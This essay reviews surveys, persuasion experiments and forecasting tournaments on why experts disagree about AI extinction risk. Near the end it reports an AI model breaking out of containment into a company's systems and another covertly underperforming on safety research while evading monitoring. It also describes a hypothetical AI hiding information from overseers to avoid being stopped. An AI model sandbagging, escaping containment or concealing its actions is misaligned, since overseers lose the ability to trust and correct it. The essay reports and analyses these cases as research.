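Field's main evidence is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who knew more tended to agree less. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers about the risks.

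Respondents one standard deviation more familiar with the idea than average would score only about 0.27 points lower on the five-point scale, while safety researchers and academics are 1.70 points apart. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.4. In the conclusion, Field describes the lack of familiarity as "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which is hard to defend on these numbers.

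Much of the correlation may come from the handful of safety researchers. They disagree almost completely that the risks are overstated, and they presumably know the term, since it is central to their field. By a rough calculation, seven such people would be enough to produce most of the −0.23. The link between knowing the term and worrying could therefore be very weak among other AI researchers.

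Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first. The safety researchers applied for a safety fellowship, presumably because they were already concerned, and would have picked up the vocabulary along the way. Both could also depend on the kind of work a person does. For instance, someone who works on large language models is more likely than a specialist in some older method to come across safety research and to see systems that make the worry plausible.

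Ignorance of the arguments doesn't seem to be the main cause of scepticism, because many people who know them are still sceptical. Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, 29% still thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Critics such as Thorstad have studied the thesis closely and reject it. Field's strongest evidence that knowledge matters concerns scalable oversight. Only 15% of the people who knew that idea believed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. However, the first group has only about 25 people and probably includes the same few safety researchers.

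### Giving people the arguments

An experiment can avoid the question of which came first, and Field ran one in the same survey. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about technologies other than AI; and an extract from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction.

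Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's dramatic text had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but it did not clearly change their beliefs either. Field suggests that people were defending settled worldviews, which may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. The reading also took less than five minutes. Longer exposure, such as the weeks of debate that one project arranged between worried experts and sceptical forecasters, might do more.

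Some respondents explained what had put them off. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected that no scientist would extend a trend line into the future and treat the result as a prediction. These readers understood the warning but thought it needed better evidence, which fits the explanation that people disagree because of their standards of evidence rather than because some lack information.

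A small pilot from 2022 provides similar evidence. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from those with papers at three top conferences. The researchers preferred material written for people in their own field, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical. The classic arguments for concern are mostly philosophical, so many researchers may have met them in the form they like least. However, Field's result for Russell shows that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it.

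AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's surveys, has tried something similar on the American public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short argument, and estimated again. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments, one of which is much like Carlsmith's.

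In the first round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The main round left out the counterarguments, and 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%.

The group had also included a dummy argument, which was presented as being about a threat to humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the three worst at raising their estimates. The worst was the argument from expert opinion. It mentioned experts who give extinction a 5% chance, and one reader suggested that participants who had started with a higher number lowered their estimates towards that figure. AI Impacts calls the poll "small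 and scrappy", and it is hard to read much into answers this noisy, but they don't suggest that a one-paragraph explanation of the problem would alarm the public.

An hour with a persuasive speaker did more. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes and then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a member of Harvard's physics department, who put counterarguments to him. Questions from the audience followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most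 people (61%) did not change their answer. Those who did were mainly people who had known less about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

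Newcomers became more worried after hearing the arguments, as the information explanation predicts, but the other results don't fit it. Before the event, people who hardly knew the arguments gave about the same estimates as people who knew them well. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of the people who knew the subject best. If knowledge produced worry, the best informed should have started with higher estimates, and the newcomers should have moved towards them instead of past them. Newcomers may just be easier to sway, or may give a speaker's view more weight for an hour or so. Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

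The study has other weaknesses. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and there was no comparison group. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when the talk might have changed their idea of how much there was to know. Nobody checked later whether the higher estimates had lasted. Soares was also a co-author of the study, so he was helping to measure how persuasive he had been. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, so the result is very weak evidence about people who build AI.

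Raising someone's estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily lead them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective. Warnings about extinction don't seem to displace other worries, though. In three online experiments described by DIZH, a digital research network of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks. They remained highly concerned about present problems even after dramatic warnings. Emma Hoes, who ran the experiments with Fabrizio Gilardi, concluded in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

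### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

The best evidence against Field's interpretation comes from Grace's survey, which had about 25 times as many respondents. In that survey, researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. AI Impacts put researchers in this group if they answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (the subject had come up in conversation a few times).

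This group gave a 5% chance of something like human extinction. They should have been the calmest if researchers were calm only because they had never come across the problem. Some of them may have written 5% for lack of a better number, but in that case we hardly need to look at what researchers have or haven't read to explain the typical researcher's 5%.

Researchers who had thought more about the subject were somewhat more worried. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". But on the question with five possible outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% whether people had thought about it a lot or a little, and the median for "extremely good" was higher among those who had thought more, at 15% compared with 10%. Grace and colleagues caution that the worry may have come before the thinking, and the same caution applies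 to Field.

Even if the whole difference between 5% and 9% comes from what people learned by thinking, that could account for only about a fifth of the gap between the typical researcher's 5% and the 25% median among AI safety leaders at the February 2026 summit. This is a rough estimate, because the surveys are too different for exact subtraction.

The months before Grace's 2023 survey provide another rough test. Two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted many signatures and so much publicity that researchers could hardly have missed the idea, yet their estimates of the risk were no higher than in the 2022 survey. Researchers may have seen the headlines without studying the arguments, though. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new ones had similar opinions.

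Familiarity with the arguments explains researchers' priorities even less well. The researchers whom Grace's team asked about Russell's warning had just read a summary of his argument. Most accepted that the problem was very important, but they still didn't make it their top priority.

### Whether the worried know too little about AI

Sceptics have their own version of the information explanation, in which people worry because they don't understand how AI works. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". Only 17% thought misunderstanding played little or no part. The question didn't specify whose concerns, and many respondents were probably thinking of the general public.

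Field's test of machine-learning knowledge gives this theory only faint support. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms, and the safety researchers did worst on the harder ones, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how neighbouring variables (the pixels in an image, say) depend on one another. But 44% of the academics had never heard of Markov random fields either, or had only heard of them. They are taught in machine-learning courses, and knowing about them is weak evidence that someone understands the systems that companies now build. Experience of training large models would be a better measure, but Field didn't ask about it. A slight difference on this test, among so few safety researchers, can't explain why they disagree so much with the academics about catastrophe.

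Highly cited researchers seem about as worried as their colleagues, while those with long experience are somewhat less worried. In Grace's data, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% among those with more than 10,000. It was 54% among people with at least five years in their current area, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. Working with real systems for so long may have taught these people that the danger is exaggerated, or they may be remembering decades in which AI progress fell short of enthusiasts' expectations.

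AI researchers' record of predicting what AI will be able to do is not impressive, though their inside knowledge ought to help. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that by the time of the Harvard event, AI had become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and was making new contributions to theoretical physics. The bad forecast about mathematics weakens the claim that people who know how the systems work can predict where the technology is going. It doesn't mean researchers are wrong about extinction, and the people who worry more may be no better at forecasting.

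Both sides have access to much the same information, except that staff at the leading companies also see unreleased models. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while in 2023 LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. All three understand machine learning and know what the argument is about.

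## What happened when worried experts and sceptical forecasters debated

Five minutes of reading or an hour's talk may be too little to change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, gave people more time in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 participants estimated the danger from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and tried to persuade one another. About half were experts on these threats. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions.

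### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. In the fourth stage, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. These rewards gave everyone a reason to share their best points and to listen.

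At the end of the debate, the median domain expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The groups also disagreed about the risk from all causes. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%.

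Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have led them to agree on good predictions, but didn't. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people who forecast the distant future run little risk of embarrassment, and so look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were. But the superforecasters ran just as little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100, so the same suspicion applies to them.

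The experts were not independent of effective altruism. Of those selected, 42% had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup doesn't make someone a member, and people who study human extinction are bound to encounter a movement that funds so much of the work. Still, the experts' 3% estimate is not an independent check on the movement's beliefs. Nor is it obviously inflated, since Grace's much broader sample of AI researchers gave a median of 5%, though for a wider range of outcomes.

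The organisers also found that people handle small probabilities badly. They asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, people gave a median answer of 5%. When asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median of one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Superforecasters have had far more practice, but mostly on events that happen often enough for someone to check their estimates. The 0.38% estimate can't be checked this way because there is no record of past human extinctions.

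### Eight weeks with eleven people on each side

Alexander suggested that views failed to converge because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was not enough for even a smart person to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that dealt only with AI. The discussions took place in April and May 2023, although a version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

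The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism had recommended the worried participants, who were all domain experts. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

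| | Worried participants (median) | Sceptical participants (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the project | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

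The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the table doesn't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. It is better evidence of why two well-informed groups continue to disagree, although people with such firm views may also be harder to persuade than most.

Neither group changed its estimates of AI risk much. The worried group's median fell by five percentage points, and the sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points. The debate may not have caused the worried group's drop, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

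Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about the disagreement: that participants had not engaged properly or understood one another, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that their worldviews differed on more than AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each on the project, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during it and in surveys afterwards. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that the two sides simply know different things. A sceptic who has spent 80 hours on the subject and can state the worried case accurately does not lack information in any ordinary sense. The worried side put in much less time, so there is some room to argue that they had not engaged enough.

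### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it very likely that powerful AI would be developed this century, meaning AI better than humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried participants expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045, with as much power over humans as humans have over other species, while the sceptics expected this about four centuries later. Some sceptics thought AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

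The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause a terrible outcome for humanity within a thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. The list of outcomes was broader than in the question about 2100. It included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The worried group thought most of this danger would come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it fairly evenly over the millennium.

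A strict longtermist should find the sceptics' answer nearly as alarming as the worried group's. If humanity might last for a billion years, losing everything in 2600 is hardly better than losing it in 2060. But the date affects what to do now, so much of this disagreement is about urgency. People who expect the danger in 2600 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know more.

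Some of the disagreement also depends on definitions. For the 2100 question, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control of all decisions to AI, which many worried people count as a catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this complaint in a comment on the team's forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome, although his other estimates were similar to the worried group's. He also asked whether AI would count as the main force in the world if people followed the advice of AIs that truly represented their interests. If the worried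 participants agreed with him, they would have given higher answers to a question about losing control.

Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Even the sceptics' final median of 0.12% implies nearly ten million expected deaths among people alive today. Some sceptics would apparently support much of what the worried experts want done.

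The team found four recurring disagreements behind the groups' different expectations of the future: how soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether even a very advanced AI would find it hard to kill every human, and how well society will respond to the danger.

These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The worried group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Neither precedent is close enough to AI to settle much. The worried group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought a poor way to predict anything.

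Personality may matter too. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which led the team to wonder whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. These are only guesses, because each side had just 11 people and the sceptics were mostly serious forecasters.

### How much one crux is worth

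A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main dispute. The participants looked for cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030, and the team worked out how much each answer could be expected to change the participants' views.

The calculation begins with a person's present estimate of the risk. She says how likely some event is, what she would think of the risk if it happened, and what she would think if it didn't. The two later estimates, weighted by how likely each case is, have to average out at the present one. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, each with an event that has a 20% chance of happening:

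- A worried person at 25% would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.
- A sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and drop to 0.41% if it didn't: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%.

The worried person's unlikely event is good news, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment, while the sceptic's is bad news, such as an AI doing real harm in pursuit of power. Learning whether the event happened would remove about 5% of the worried person's uncertainty about the catastrophe and 9% of the sceptic's, as measured by entropy, the usual mathematical measure of uncertainty. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux about this strong.

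Cruxes that would bring the two sides together were harder to find. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see theoretical dangers demonstrated. If no such AI were found, the worried group would become somewhat less worried, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The team calculated that, for the median pair of one worried and one sceptical participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

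Part of the reason the gap narrows so little is mathematical. Suppose a worried person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% agree that an event has a 20% chance of happening. Averaged over whether it happens or not, her estimate will stay at 25% and his at 1%, so the gap between them will average 24 points, however strongly either of them reacts. The gap can shrink on average only if they also disagree about how likely the event is, because then at least one of them has misjudged its probability. The team similarly wrote in its forum post that if a question existed that would predictably settle the matter, the two sides would already disagree less.

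The groups' strongest cruxes also differed. The worried group's were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities and AI's effects on the economy in the next few years were weak cruxes for both groups, although people often argue about them.

A large change in a sceptic's estimate can also look small in percentage points. A move from 1% to 3.37% more than triples his estimate but closes only a tenth of a 24-point gap. And the 5% figure is an average over all the possible answers. If the worried person in the example got her good news, her estimate would fall to 6.2% and close most of the gap, but she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance of that.

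Each group also had a highly informative crux about whether their own peers would change their minds. The team thinks this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though plain deference to friends and colleagues would look the same in the data.

### Whose forecasts have held up

By September 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more:

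| What AI achieved | Probability the experts had given it | Probability the superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

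The more worried group had the better record on AI but did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts had also expected machines to capture about twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters had, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Perhaps the experts just expected every kind of technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did.

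Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about any of the long-term risks. So nobody can yet use these track records to judge whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later checked predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters had given more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence, as defined in Grace's survey, would lead to something as bad as extinction. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual).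 They were too high for one coding test and too low for tests of hacking and computer use.

Predictions about the wider world were less accurate. The forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

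These people can reasonably claim to understand where AI is going in the short run. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, while the tournament's forecasters had to look about three years ahead, and the survey can't show whether sceptics would have done worse. Among the 421, those who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

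*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), written from inside the worried camp, describes the same unevenness. It revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early and much-admired forecast, and finds that its technical predictions mostly came true while most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. This bears on the fourth disagreement that Rosenberg's team identified, because a person can be very good at predicting what AI will be able to do and still be a poor judge of how society will respond.

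### What a standing panel has found since 2025

The institute now surveys a larger group every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Even so, most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

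The superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts on how much AI will affect society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this in the summer of 2025 and again in the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them in nine months.

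On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined here as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all of their non-physical work. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The median superforecaster also expects AI to be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, so they seem to change their minds in response to evidence, at least about what AI can do.

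The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. For a smaller AI-caused disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median superforecaster gave a higher chance (70%) than the median expert (62%).

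Faster AI progress multiplies the experts' estimate by five. The final medians in the 2023 debate differed by a factor of more than 150. Disagreement about the speed of progress up to 2030 could therefore explain only a small part of that gap, unless the debaters' estimates depended far more on speed than the experts' do.

Without any assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The figure for a catastrophe from any cause was 10%, half of what the tournament's experts had said in 2022 and almost the same as what its superforecasters had said. The experts' figure is more likely to have fallen because LEAP recruited a different mix of experts than because the world has become safer. If so, estimates of expert opinion depend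 a good deal on which experts an organiser invites.

The institute also asked four leading AI models the same question, and their median answer was 12.3%, compared with 5% for the human experts. An AI model had matched the superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. But among the tournament's human forecasters, accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to views on long-range risk, and there is little reason to assume the two are related in AI models.

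Forecasters on the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Since the panel's first report, critics have objected that forecasters who expected less than this had no option to choose. A member of the research team replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so the slow one also covered anything slower. The objection is weaker for software now that AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Still, the 2% applies to a world with a good deal of AI progress, and the panel has no separate figure for a world in which progress stalls.

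Another complaint exposed a mistake. The institute had announced that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after the blogger titotal explained the error. This mistake doesn't affect the 2% and 10% figures, because forecasters had to assume one scenario or the other.

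The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median expert also expected yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 to be about 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. So the experts see both much more danger and much more to gain in rapid progress. Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and agree on the benefits could still disagree about whether AI should move fast or be stopped.

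### The demonstrations that sceptics asked for

In 2023 the sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than arguments would. Three reports from the second half of 2026 come close to the kind of demonstration they meant.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI model broke out of containment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike most earlier evidence of this kind, the incident affected a real company. The breach alone does not establish that the model was seeking power, but it undermines the assumption that developers can reliably contain a capable system.

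On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never done so. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the testers had asked for the attack, so it doesn't show what such a model would do without that request.

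OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this.

Both sides can cite that result in their favour. The drop went along with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, so a sceptic may see a system with decent values that should have refused openly. A worried reader will point out that the model acted on its own judgement against its users' wishes and hid it, and that the people responsible for catching this mostly failed to. Thorstad took comfort from an older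 model that refused a monstrous request for the right reasons, but good reasons are less comforting when a model conceals what it is doing.

None of the three reports describes an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the combination the debaters named in 2023. METR or a similar group could still find one before 2030. If that finding were as strong as the crux in Rosenberg's example, it would raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 1% to a little over 3%, still well below the 20% at which the worried participants finished.

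## The reasons people give in interviews and essays

The people who debated AI in 2023 had unusually firm views about it. The fullest record of how ordinary AI researchers respond to the argument is a set of 97 interviews from February and March 2022. In *Interviews*, Vael Gates, who was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, reports picking 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations.

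The invitations described a study of how AI researchers see their field and did not mention AI safety. Gates paid the participants and talked to those in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* for 40 to 60 minutes each on Zoom. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people invited from the conferences responded, and thought this favoured sociable people who liked discussing their work or wanted the money. The 97 participants had a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

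### What 97 AI researchers objected to

Gates asked when AGI, loosely described as AI that might replace all current human jobs, would arrive. Three-quarters of interviewees said at some point that it would come. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years and 40% gave one 50 to 200 years away, though some people gave more than one range. Another 22% of interviewees thought it would never come, mostly because they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

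Gates then described an imaginary AI chief executive that was told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Its designers might fail to express their goals mathematically, so it might pursue slightly different ones. If it noticed that people kept stopping its plans, it might start leaving things out of the memos it sent them for approval. Gates asked what people thought of the general claim behind each story.

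| Claim | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Common objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 55 of 95 | 58 of 95 | Researchers will solve this in the normal course of development; humans have alignment problems too; testing will catch faults before release; designers will choose better objectives; alignment needn't be perfect |
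| Highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, and this is dangerous | 55 of 91 | 51 of 91 | Designers won't choose objectives that have this effect; people or other AIs will oversee the system |

The numbers overlap, so at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first claim in the same conversation. Many of these researchers evidently had no settled opinion. Seventeen people said misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and eleven said AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

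In most of the common objections, the critic accepts that a badly designed AI could do harm but assumes that somebody will design it well, test it or supervise it.

Only 41% of interviewees had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety. About 30 of the 55 people who accepted the first claim had never heard of alignment, so a researcher can find the argument sound on first hearing it. Those who accepted both claims also tended to have stronger citation records and to work at better-ranked universities. This is weak evidence against the idea that the argument convinces only people who know little about AI, but with so many comparisons, some correlations will appear by chance.

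People who accepted the argument were no keener to work on the problem. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the first claim had no interest in alignment research, compared with 69% of those who didn't. Gates often didn't ask people who had rejected the arguments about alignment work, so the sceptics who did answer were probably the more open-minded ones. Some who weren't interested said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, and others wanted to see examples of it in current systems first.

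Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who replied to a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it. None of the 12 had expressed an interest in alignment research. Lasting effects were more common among people who had not accepted the first claim, and the email had no question about which way their beliefs had moved. All these figures are rough because one person sorted most of the answers into categories and nobody systematically checked the sorting.

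### Doubters inside effective altruism

Effective altruists disagree among themselves about AI. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) collects arguments from interviews with 22 members who either found it implausible that AI could cause human extinction or thought the movement overrated AI safety. Trötzmüller recruited them by asking in the movement's Reddit, Slack and Facebook groups for people who thought the concern was overblown, so the interviews don't measure how common such doubts are.

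Of the 22, nine in ten had spent at least ten hours on the subject, four in ten had spent at least 100, and a quarter worked with AI professionally. They were less involved in effective altruism, and about two-thirds spent no more than five hours a week on it.

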